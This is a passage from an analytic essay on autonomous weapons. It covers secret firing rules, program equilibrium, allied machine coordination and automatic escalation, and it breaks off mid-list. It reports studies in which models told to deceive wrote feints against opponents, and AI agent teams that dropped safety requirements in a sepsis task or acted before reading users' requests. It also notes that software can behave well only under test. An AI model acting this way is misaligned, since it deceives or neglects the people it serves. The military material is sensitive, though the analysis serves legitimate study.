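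The United States publishes its general policy on autonomous weapons but not the details. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to counter China. According to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, the Pentagon kept secret which autonomous weapons it had chosen and how it would use them, partly to protect its advantage and its technology. The report recommends putting accuracy ahead of explainability, because the networks such weapons need are too complex to explain in terms people can understand. A rival would then face machines whose decision rules are both secret and hard to interpret. This difficulty may also restrain the owner. According to the report, US leaders would probably limit autonomous weapons during a blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation and because it is hard to see how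 such models reach decisions.

Secrecy also has a political disadvantage. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe how a state that signals a secret capability gains political advantage but may make the capability less useful in war. They find that states are more likely to signal when they could duplicate the capability and when the rival might be unable to counter it. A rival that learns a firing rule may be able to counter it just by stopping one metre short of the point that triggers fire. Governments will therefore probably guard firing rules more closely than many of the weapons that use them.

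### Why neither side can test the combination

A and B can each test their own software, but what happens in the strait depends on both. Suppose A's boats warn an approaching drone by locking a targeting radar on to it, and B's drones attack anything that locks on to them. A doesn't discover the problem in testing because its practice targets never respond to a radar lock by attacking. B doesn't discover it either, because only attackers lock on to its drones in exercises. The problem would first appear in the strait, when a warning from one of A's boats triggered an attack by one of B's drones.

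A could simulate B's drones, but it would have to guess their rules. Even if those rules consisted of only 20 yes-or-no settings, there would be about a million possible versions, and running each for a minute would take two years. Spies and past encounters could shorten the list, though A could never be sure that the right version was still on it.

A joint exercise would help only if both sides brought the software they would use in a crisis, and each has good reasons not to. Testing a program from the outside is also limited because its owner can make it behave well on every input the tester tries and differently on all the others, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out. Such tests deter cheating only if the program cannot tell a test from a real encounter.

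### How doubt alone can start a fight

Suppose one of A's boats and one of B's drones are in range of each other, and each must choose to fire or hold fire before seeing what the other does. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds fire | B fires |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 0, 0 | −20, −5 |
| **A fires** | −5, −20 | −10, −10 |

A side loses 5 if it fires on a rival that was holding, because this causes a diplomatic crisis, and 20 if it holds while the rival fires. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold if it is confident enough that the other will too. Both sides holding is an equilibrium, and so is both sides firing.

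Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold. Holding gives A an average of −20 × (1 − *q*), and firing gives it −5*q* − 10 × (1 − *q*). Holding is better when

−20 × (1 − *q*) > −5*q* − 10 × (1 − *q*)

which simplifies to 5*q* > 10 × (1 − *q*), and therefore:

**hold fire when *q* > 2/3**

If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will hold, A expects −8 from holding and −7 from firing, so A fires. If B has the same doubt about A, B fires too. Each then loses 10, although neither would have lost anything if both had held.

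The earlier formula for when to fire gives the same threshold. A loses 5 more by firing wrongly than by holding fire, and 10 more by failing to fire at an attacker than by firing, so A should fire when the chance of an attack exceeds 5/(5 + 10), or one-third. But the chance of an attack may now depend on what B thinks A believes, whereas A's beliefs do not affect whether a contact is a fishing boat.

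Secrecy causes harm because A cannot see B's code and must act on *q*, its 60 percent guess. B may have programmed every drone to hold, and A would hold too if it knew this. Because it doesn't, A fires on a drone that was never going to attack.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a fight that neither wanted. The version printed in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) starts with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

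Schelling first gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. He expected fear to multiply these risks, but found that the choice instead switches abruptly from restraint to attack once the risk passes a threshold. In the strait example, the threshold is one-third. If each side's software has a known 30 percent chance of firing when it should hold, both sides still choose to hold. If B's figure rises to 35 percent, A fires, and B, foreseeing this, fires as well.

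This result depends on both sides seeing the two probabilities. Schelling deliberately assumed this, because otherwise he would have had to specify what each side guesses about the other, what it guesses the other guesses, and so on without end. The assumption fails when each side's software is secret. Suppose A thinks there is a 25 percent chance that B's drones will fire no matter what. A would hold fire if it were sure that B's drones would otherwise do the same. But B cannot see A's settings either, so even a cautious B might fire out of fear. If A thinks the chance of a cautious B firing is above one in nine, its estimate of the total chance that B fires exceeds one-third, and A fires.

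*Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* presents a model in which more weapons always help to keep the peace when both sides have the same information, but can make peace either easier or harder to sustain when they have different information.

Schelling described how fear can build up gradually between two sides, and his account applies well to machines. A warning system can miss real attacks or raise false alarms, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid therefore accepts more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then accepts more false alarms too.

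Suppose each side's software wrongly fires in 2 percent of encounters, plus half the rate its owner expects from the other side. The two rates settle at 4 percent, since 4 is 2 plus half of 4. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's rate instead of half, they settle at 20 percent. If each adds the whole rate, they never settle. Now suppose each side adds half again but, because the settings are secret, overestimates the other's rate by two percentage points. That error alone raises both real rates from 4 to 6 percent.

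### Programs that can read each other

Opening the code can do more than correct a mistaken belief. Suppose one payoff in the strait example changes, so that firing on a rival that holds earns 5 because the winner takes control of the channel. If B holds, A gets 5 by firing and 0 by holding. If B fires, A loses 10 by firing and 20 by holding. Firing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both fire and lose 10 each. Trust would not help in this prisoner's dilemma, because each side would fire even if it were certain that its rival would hold.

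Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how programs can escape this trap in a single encounter. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other. In the strait, both governments could load the following rule:

**If the other side's program is identical to this one, hold fire. Otherwise, fire.**

When A and B both load this program, each copy compares the two texts, finds that they match and holds fire, so both sides get 0. If B secretly swaps in a program that fires, the texts no longer match and A's program fires too. B then gets −10 at best instead of 0. The same reasoning applies to A, so neither gains by changing its program, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It works because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

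*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the rule to papers from 1984 and 1988. Tennenholtz showed more generally that programs that can read each other's code can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Mutual firing also remains an equilibrium, so readable code makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

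If B hides its code, A's program has nothing to compare. Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which each player can always change what its program does without changing anything the opponent can observe. Leaving aside randomised choices, the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game without readable programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both sides fire. In the assurance game, it is still stable for both to hold fire, but they have to trust each other to reach that outcome. Secrecy therefore does more harm when each side is tempted to attack a rival that holds fire.

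### Making conditional restraint less fragile

Two navies would never run identical software, and a rule of cooperating only with identical copies fails when the programs differ even trivially. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the programs defect against each other.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) has programs search for a proof instead of comparing texts. In the strait, each program would hold fire only if it could prove that the other would hold fire against it. Nobody can exploit such a program, because anything it has correctly proved is true. Two such programs can both hold fire, even though each needs proof about the other, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It states that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true",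 it can prove the claim itself. If there is a proof that both programs hold fire, both will find it and hold fire, so the claim is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the claim is therefore provable, and both programs hold fire if they search for long enough.

A simpler method is for one program to simulate the other. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise does what the opponent would do against it. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 percent, a chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this method treats two programs alike if they behave the same, even if their code differs.

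Full access to a rival's code is unlikely, so partial access matters more. Duclaux and colleagues had eight small programs play a prisoner's dilemma and varied how much each one learned about its opponent. When programs had to be 80 percent confident before cooperating, every simulated population defected if programs received 47 percent of the information that would identify the opponent, and cooperated if they received 48 percent. When programs demanded certainty, cooperation required full transparency. The exact figures apply only to these eight programs, but cautious military planners might likewise disclose quite a lot and see no benefit.

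Language models can predict some of a program's behavior from its source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was correct for about 88 percent of the programs, and for about 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The researchers then had models write programs for two repeated games after seeing the opponent's previous program. Models told to deceive wrote feints and tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the others, but did not earn substantially more than their opponents. Readable code therefore did lead to attempts at exploitation, though they gained little in these two games.

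Those were 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at such work. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked proofs behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. For short programs, the main obstacle is now probably obtaining the code rather than understanding it. A large neural network would remain opaque even after A obtained it. If B handed over its whole image-recognition network, A could test it on as many pictures as it liked but could not prove what the drone would do in every situation.

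### Secret threats and doubtful promises

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will answer any nuclear attack by destroying life on Earth, but a rogue American general sends his bombers before the Soviets have announced it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce the problem of deterring with secret capabilities, which a rival cannot take into account if it does not know about them.

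Suppose B's drones will sink any boat that crosses a certain line. A gains 3 by crossing if the drones don't fire and loses 20 if they do. A stays out only if it thinks the chance of being sunk is above 3/(3 + 20), or about 13 percent. If the rule is secret and A guesses 5 percent, A crosses and B's drones sink the boat. B could have avoided this fight by announcing the rule.

An announcement works only if A believes it. B wants A to believe in the line whether or not B's drones enforce it, and issuing a statement takes almost no effort. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement, just as it would learn nothing from a mark that impostors can copy.

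A promise of restraint has the same weakness, and software makes it worse. Suppose A inspects B's drones and confirms that they never fire first, but each week afterwards there is a 5 percent chance that B loads an update that makes them fire first. After seven weeks, the chance that the inspected rule still applies is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. After eight weeks it is 66 percent, just below the two-thirds that A needs in the assurance game, so A fires, even if B has not changed the code. Unless A can verify which version is running, it can rely on the inspection for only a limited time.

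Physical changes can reassure a rival for longer because they take longer to reverse. Schelling noted that a country can sometimes protect itself by visibly weakening its ability to launch a surprise attack, since that removes the rival's reason to strike first. He compared this to business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. In the strait, B could keep its armed drones in port, where A can count them.

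### When secrecy keeps the peace

There is a serious case for keeping the rules secret. In the firing-distance example, suppose A gains 1 for every 100 metres it gets closer than 1,500 metres, but loses 20 if it is fired on. If A knows that B's drones fire at 1,000 metres, it stops just outside that distance and gains 5. If A knows only that the distance is between 500 and 1,500 metres, with every value equally likely, it does better to stay at 1,500. Moving to 1,400 metres would give it a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20, an average loss of 1.1. Secrecy therefore keeps A about 500 metres farther away without B having to fire.

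Opacity can deter in a similar way. Schelling argued that a threat can work even if nobody is certain to carry it out, as long as the situation might get out of control. Given the payoffs for crossing the line, a known 15 percent chance that a drone fires is enough to keep A out, even if B's officers cannot say when it will. But about one in seven of the boats that cross anyway will come under fire, and some of their crews may not have known of the danger. In the model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the risk of accidental or inadvertent nuclear escalation may require states to spend more or less on conventional forces for deterrence.

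Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, argue that secrecy can reduce the number of weapons. In their model, a strong country may attack a weak one that might have acquired advanced weapons. If inspections reveal that the weak country has none, an opportunistic attacker strikes, so the weak country has a strong reason to arm. If it can refuse inspections, the attacker's doubt about its weapons gives it some protection, and it has less reason to arm.

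Similar logic applies to B's drones. Suppose A gains 1 from attacking a camera drone and loses 9 from attacking an armed one. If A cannot tell them apart, it leaves them all alone once more than a tenth are armed, so 11 armed drones protect a fleet of 100. B would have to arm all 100 to protect them all if A could tell which were armed.

Baliga and Sjöström accept that doubt can also lead a strong country to mistakenly attack one that turns out to be armed. They cite Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove the doubt, fearing that his enemies would attack if they knew. The United States invaded in 2003 anyway and gave those weapons as a main reason. In their model, openness is also better when arming is so expensive that the weak country would not do it even if everyone could see that it was unarmed.

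There is some experimental evidence that secrecy about weapons can strengthen deterrence. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), pairs of participants earned money and bought weapons over several rounds. A participant with more weapons than their partner could pay to strike, which wiped out almost all of the partner's future earnings and any ability to strike back. Deterrence was stronger when participants could not see each other's stocks.

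Which side is right depends largely on whether fear or greed would start the fight. In the assurance game, A fires because it is not sure enough that B will hold. Suppose instead that firing on a rival that holds has a payoff of 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but that a fight has a payoff of −30 for each side. A then fires only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will hold. If A is 60 percent sure, firing has an expected payoff of −9 and holding −8, so A holds. Doubt therefore prevents the fight here, although it starts one in the assurance game, and a believable promise never to fire would give the other side a reason to attack.

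The effect of secrecy also depends on what B hides. A has a reason to leave B's drone alone if the drone might hit back, but a reason to destroy it if it might strike first. The model of Baliga and Sjöström and the experiment of Abbink and colleagues both concern hidden weapons, so they are better evidence about keeping an arsenal secret than about hiding a rule for firing first. Games that vary what players know about a rival's AI offer a closer test of hidden rules.

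A boat also needs room to retreat if it is to be cautious. Staying 1,500 metres away gives it time to be careful, but it cannot keep that distance if it has to escort a troopship through the strait. A secret firing distance does not help fishing crews, because they may not know it exists.

B would probably do best to disclose that its drones in the strait never fire first but keep secret how they respond to an attack. A would then have less reason to strike early and little information to exploit. But this works only while A believes the promise, which B could break with an overnight software update.

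## Coordination among machines that were not built together

An overnight software update can surprise an ally as well as a rival. Suppose Country C, which until now has sent only crewed aircraft, adds 20 uncrewed boats to A's 20 in the strait. Although C wants A's boats to succeed, the two fleets can still collide, chase the same target or shoot at each other, because different companies built them and nobody designed them to work together.

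### What allied machines have to share

| Information | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Positions | A's boat treats C's boat as an unknown contact |
| Labels | C fires on a boat that A has already identified as a fishing boat |
| Target assignments | Both fleets attack one drone and let another through |
| Cease-fire orders | C's boats keep firing after A has discovered a mistake |

A shared label also needs a record of which sensor produced it. Suppose 1 percent of contacts are hostile and one of A's boats detects evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability that a contact is hostile to about 9 percent. If C's boat passes that report back as its own and A's software counts it again, the probability rises to about 50 percent without any new evidence.

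NATO allies often cannot share even their positions. During exercises in Estonia in May 2026, British and French soldiers carried phones that mapped their own country's troops but not each other's, and neither could see Estonian radar data, according to ABC News' *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (2026). In another exercise, American soldiers photographed their maps and posted the pictures in a group chat. Italian troops had the same phones and software as the Americans but could not exchange data with them, so identical equipment does not solve the problem.

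US Army engineers have since built a system called the Data Backbone, which all NATO members have agreed to back. Each country decides what it shares. *US Army officials want unique 'data backbone' to power NATO eastern defense* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that NATO is aiming for a first counter-drone capability on its eastern flank in 2027. The Data Backbone is modelled on DELTA, Ukraine's shared digital map. When more Russian missiles than usual began getting through, Ukrainian engineers used DELTA's data to work out in under an hour that the missiles were diving from a different altitude. *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, by an analyst at the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that connecting systems in this way has mattered more to Ukraine's operations than AI has.

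### When the links drop

A shared map is of little use to a boat that cannot receive it. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none.

Suppose each boat has a 10 percent chance of missing any given message because of jamming. A cease-fire order sent once to 40 boats then reaches all of them only about 1.5 percent of the time, and on average four boats keep firing. A and C could instead make each boat's permission to attack expire after ten minutes unless the boat receives a new one. A lost message would then stop a boat from firing. But B could disarm both fleets by jamming them for ten minutes. That risk is more acceptable for boats that guard only themselves than for boats escorting a troopship.

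Target assignment fails in a different way, when several interceptors target the same drone and leave others untouched. Suppose ten drones attack, and A and C each have five interceptors that never miss. With working links, each interceptor targets a different drone and none gets through. Without links, if each interceptor picks a target at random, any given drone has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of not being targeted, so three or four get through on average. If all ten interceptors run the same software on the same sensor data, they may all target the same drone, and the other nine get through.

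Giving each interceptor its own number would help, since number 1 could take the first drone, number 2 the second, and so on. An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) supports this idea. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs when the agents received no number, 5.1 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Different numbers also helped Gemini, but Haiku agents made the same choice whatever they received.

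Numbering works only if everyone lists the drones in the same order. Suppose A's interceptors count from north to south and C's count from the most dangerous to the least, and C keeps its ranking method secret to protect its technology. A's five take the first five drones on A's list, and C's five take the last five on C's list. If the two orders are unrelated, on average half of C's interceptors duplicate A's, and two or three drones get through. Ten interceptors from either country would have covered all ten drones. C could prevent the duplication by disclosing the order in which its interceptors take targets, without revealing how its software recognises them.

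### Why two competent boats can collide

Suppose one of A's boats meets one of C's head-on in a narrow channel. If each turns to its own left, or each to its own right, they pass safely. If one turns left and the other right, both steer into the same water and collide.

A trained its software by self-play, in which copies of a program practise with each other. Its copies settled on passing on the left, while C's settled on the right. Both fleets pass every test at home. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, in which robots trained separately by self-play would crash half the time. Written navigation rules settle the passing side for ordinary ships, but they do not cover everything two military drones might have to coordinate, such as which one breaks off when both are chasing the same target.

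Computer scientists study this problem under two names, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as designing an agent that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The designer has no control over those teammates. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed zero-shot coordination, in which all the designers want their agents to work with strangers and may agree on a general training method, but the agents never train together.

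A game with ten levers shows why the difference matters. Two players each pull a lever without talking and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent built to fit in with partners trained by self-play picks one of the nine at random, because each partner has settled on one of them. Two such agents match one time in nine. Agents designed for zero-shot coordination both pull the tenth lever and score 0.9 every time. Slowing down in the channel is like pulling the tenth lever, since it takes a little longer but works whichever way the other boat turns.

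Language models have often missed the safe option when working with unfamiliar partners. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The player who sees the animal can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees it too. The light is useless unless both players already agree on what it means, so strangers should remove the wall and take a certain 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a light usually means "cat", while GPT-5.2 called "dog" the natural reading. Two much smaller models usually removed the wall. When the researchers gave every agent a short written warning against arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently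 chose the safe option.

Newer models coordinate much better with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote programs for cooperative games and improved them by testing each program only with copies of itself. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs trained by ordinary self-play scored 195 with their own partner and 40 with one from a separate training run. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 213 and 211, respectively. When the agents were given the written conventions that human players use in the card game Hanabi, their programs also played well with a bot that hobbyists had built around those conventions.

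Allies such as A and C could therefore agree on written principles and keep their code secret. The software would be an ordinary program, so a boat may not need a large AI model aboard to run it. But the researchers told the agents to aim for compatibility with strangers, and both players always shared the same score. A navy that orders software only to protect its own boats may not get the same result.

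Shared conventions also do not help when a partner breaks down. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat from one company stalled and a boat from a rival company ran into it at speed. Reuters reported that this and another accident had resulted in part from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes the July crash as apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels.

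### From one pair to a fleet

Every boat added to the strait can meet every boat already there, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of boats:

**pairs among *n* systems = *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2**

Suppose each pair of machines has an independent 0.1 percent chance per day of a mismatch, such as turning to opposite sides. The chance of a day with no mismatches is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of pairs.

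| Systems | Pairs | Chance of at least one mismatch per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4% |
| 20 | 190 | 17% |
| 40 | 780 | 54% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 96% |

A test of one pair of boats would probably find no mismatch for months, yet a fleet of 40 would have one on more than half of all days. The fleet estimate is too high if many boats never meet. If only a tenth of the 780 pairs come near each other on a given day, the chance of a mismatch that day falls to about 7.5 percent. Keeping the two fleets in separate areas is therefore a simple way to reduce the risk.

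The independence assumption is harder to defend. Suppose all 40 boats use the same collision-avoidance program, which fails under a kind of jamming that occurs one day in a thousand. Each pair still has a 0.1 percent daily chance of a mismatch, and the fleet still averages 0.78 mismatches a day over the long run. But the chance of any mismatch on a given day is now only 0.1 percent, and on a day when the program fails, all 780 pairs are at risk at once.

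With independent errors, the officers in charge would have a 79 percent chance of seeing a mismatch within two days and could start fixing the cause. With the shared fault, they would have a 69 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong for a year, and could then lose much of the fleet in an afternoon. A shared fault is easier to find on a test range because any two boats will show it, but only if the testers think to try that kind of jamming.

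### What teams of AI agents get wrong

Two recent studies tested whether AI agents that do well alone also do well in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

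Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview, the smallest of any model, and 12 to 17 points for the others. A model's behaviour alone or in one kind of team was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another kind of team.

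The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders finished their own modules, but teams less often tested the whole program, noticed that it missed patients or tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. An AI model assessed the behaviours from transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it was also shown each run's result, which may have exaggerated the link. The explanation was also weaker for the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one coder responsibility for safety and authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everybody.

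In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different person, which is closer to the position of two allied navies. The study tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, compared with 30 percent for a team that could exchange messages and 7 percent for a team that could not. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent.

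Agents often acted before reading their messages. In a setting where agents placed group orders, one person's special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams honoured the request in 46 percent of plain reruns, and in 73 percent when a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. In a simulated clinic where agents could read shared patient notes, however, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, succeeding 81 percent of the time compared with about 70 percent with them.

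None of these agents controlled weapons, faced an enemy or had only seconds to act. They were also language models, which can leave a job to a colleague in a sense that a target selector ranking objects by a formula cannot. The percentages are therefore almost useless for estimating how often A's and C's boats would fail. The failures are more informative, because they came from how the work was divided. If every boat checks only its own targets, there may be nobody checking whether the fleet as a whole is shooting at an ally. People have the same weakness, as the delay in ordering a cease-fire aboard the Gettysburg showed.

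The rule about unread messages would be the easiest to apply. A boat could check for cease-fire orders and friendly position reports just before each shot, which would take a fraction of a second. It should check only authenticated messages of these two kinds, or B could delay every shot by flooding the network. A single coordinator is harder to rely on, because its advantage disappears when B jams its link.

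### Coordinating with a rival without talking

A and B have no shared measure of success, and they may not be communicating. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists collaborative teammates among the key assumptions of ad hoc teamwork, and B is not a collaborative teammate. But both sides usually want to avoid a fight that neither chose, which gives them something to coordinate on.

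In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling studied how people coordinate without communicating. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon has no advantage over 11:40 except that each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

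He thought that limits in war can arise in the same way. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely refrained from using poison gas against each other. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom.

In the strait, the crewed ships of A and B might have kept at least 1,000 metres apart for years without anyone writing this down. If each side chose at random among ten possible distances, they would choose the same one 10 percent of the time. If each had an 80 percent chance of choosing 1,000 metres because it is a round number, they would choose the same distance about 64 percent of the time.

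A number that is round for one side may not be round for the other. A's navy might measure in nautical miles and keep one nautical mile (1,852 metres) away, while B's keeps 2,000 metres away. A's boat at 1,900 metres would then respect A's limit but break B's. The models tested by Hayler and colleagues had a similar problem when one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow on it. Some programs chose the lever that paid more, and others chose the one with the arrow. Many programs also relied on alphabetical order, which can change with the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

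A machine can keep an unspoken limit only if someone tells it that the limit exists. Young officers learn these limits from older officers. A programmer who works from written orders will leave them out, and a program trained to take the clearest possible photographs will learn to go closer than the limits allow.

A could instead have software look for customs in its records. Suppose B's boats would stay outside 1,000 metres in 80 percent of encounters without a custom, and in 98 percent with one. Ten encounters without a crossing would then favour the custom by about 8 to 1, and 30 would favour it by about 440 to 1. An update to B's software resets this count too. A also has to test its own updates against the old distance, because B may mistake a change in behaviour caused by an update for a change in policy.

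The boat then needs a margin for error. If its distance estimates typically err by 50 metres and it aims for exactly 1,000, it will cross the line about half the time. Aiming for 1,100 reduces this to about 2 percent.

For the custom to last, each side also has to tolerate some accidental crossings by the other. If B's boats cross by accident in 2 percent of encounters and A's boats abandon the limit after a single crossing, the custom lasts 50 encounters on average. If A's boats wait for two crossings in a row, it lasts about 2,550 encounters. That figure again assumes independent errors, but an hour of jamming could push several boats across the line one after another. B could also exploit the two-crossing rule by deliberately crossing in every other encounter.

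Hayler and colleagues used an automated search to find written principles that help agents coordinate. Under the resulting principles, an agent should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by its partner. A's boat would therefore stay 2,000 metres away, which satisfies both versions of the limit. This caution does little harm with an ally, but it can be harmful with a rival, because B may notice that A's boats always accept the larger distance and start behaving as if the limit were 2,500. A's boats can keep a distance on their own, but people should decide whether to accept a new one.

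## How automatic responses on two sides can escalate a clash

If one of A's boats drifts inside the unwritten limit, one of B's drones may fire a warning shot, and A's other boats may respond before any officer notices. How bad this gets depends on how strongly each side's machines respond and whether anyone can stop them in time.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Deliberate escalation is a step a government takes knowing it will make the conflict worse. B's government might order its drones to sink a patrol boat, hoping A will leave the strait.

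Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but the other sees the act as more serious than intended. For example, side A might jam side B's radio links for an hour to protect a convoy, and B's officers might mistake the jamming for the start of an invasion.

In accidental escalation, nobody intended the act. One of B's armed drones might lose its position, fly into A's harbour and explode there.

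Threats may deter a deliberate attack, but they cannot prevent a software fault, and they make misunderstandings more likely. After an accident, records and a quick explanation help more than threats. A has to choose its response before it knows which kind of escalation it is facing.

Automatic weapons also blur these categories. B's engineers may deliberately program a drone to fire on any radar that locks on to it, without anyone intending a particular shot it fires. A clash can also begin with an accident, grow through misunderstanding and end with a government's deliberate decision to retaliate.

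### A simple feedback model

Suppose A's boat fires one missile by mistake, and each side's software answers with 1.2 times the force it perceives. B answers with 1.2 missiles on average, and A answers that with 1.44. Each exchange, meaning one answer from each side, therefore multiplies the force by 1.44:

**force after *n* exchanges = first force × 1.44ⁿ**

A clash can escalate even if neither side wants a bigger fight. If both sides program their machines to match an attack exactly, but their sensors overestimate each attack by 20 percent, the force will be about 38 times its starting level after ten exchanges in which each side responds once.

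If an exchange takes two seconds, the 38-fold growth takes 20 seconds. An officer who needs a minute to understand the situation and send a stop order would send it after 30 exchanges, when the formula gives a 56,000-fold increase. Nobody has that many missiles, so the boats would have fired all of theirs before the order arrived. If an exchange takes an hour, the same ten exchanges take ten hours, and the two governments can talk before the second shot.

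Several changes would stop the growth. The table assumes two seconds per exchange and 60 missiles on each side.

| Rule on both sides | What happens |
|---|---|
| Answer with 1.2 times the perceived force | Both run out of missiles in under 20 seconds |
| The same, but never more than five missiles per answer | Fire levels off after nine seconds, and both run out after about half a minute |
| The same, but no more than ten missiles in total without a person's approval | Fire stops within ten seconds, after 20 missiles |
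| Answer with 0.8 times the perceived force | Fire dies away after about five missiles in total |

Capping each response barely helps, because it limits how fast the boats fire but not how long they keep firing. Capping the total works better, although B could provoke A's boats into using up their allowance and then launch its real attack. The fight ends by itself with most of the missiles unfired only if the response factor is below one.

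One side can stop the growth alone, because growth depends on the product of the two factors. If B answers with 1.2 times what it perceives, A can stop the growth by answering with less than 1/1.2, or about 0.83, times what it perceives. A then takes more fire than it returns, and B may exploit this if it notices. A also has to guess B's factor, because B keeps it secret.

Real clashes do not grow this smoothly. A side may switch from shooting at boats to bombing the port they came from, and a government whose sailors have died may not scale its response to the attack. The model is still useful because people often confuse the response factors, which determine whether a clash grows, with speed, which determines whether anyone can intervene.

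### The flash-war argument

Scharre listed unintended escalation in a crisis among the possible results of a failure in an autonomous weapon. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer developed the idea in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), where even a glint of sunlight, mistaken for a rocket flame, might set two opposing swarms on each other. Later authors have added comparisons with financial markets. The argument has four premises:

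1. Each side's machines respond automatically when certain conditions are met.
2. They respond faster than people can follow.
3. Supervisors cannot interrupt their own machines in time.
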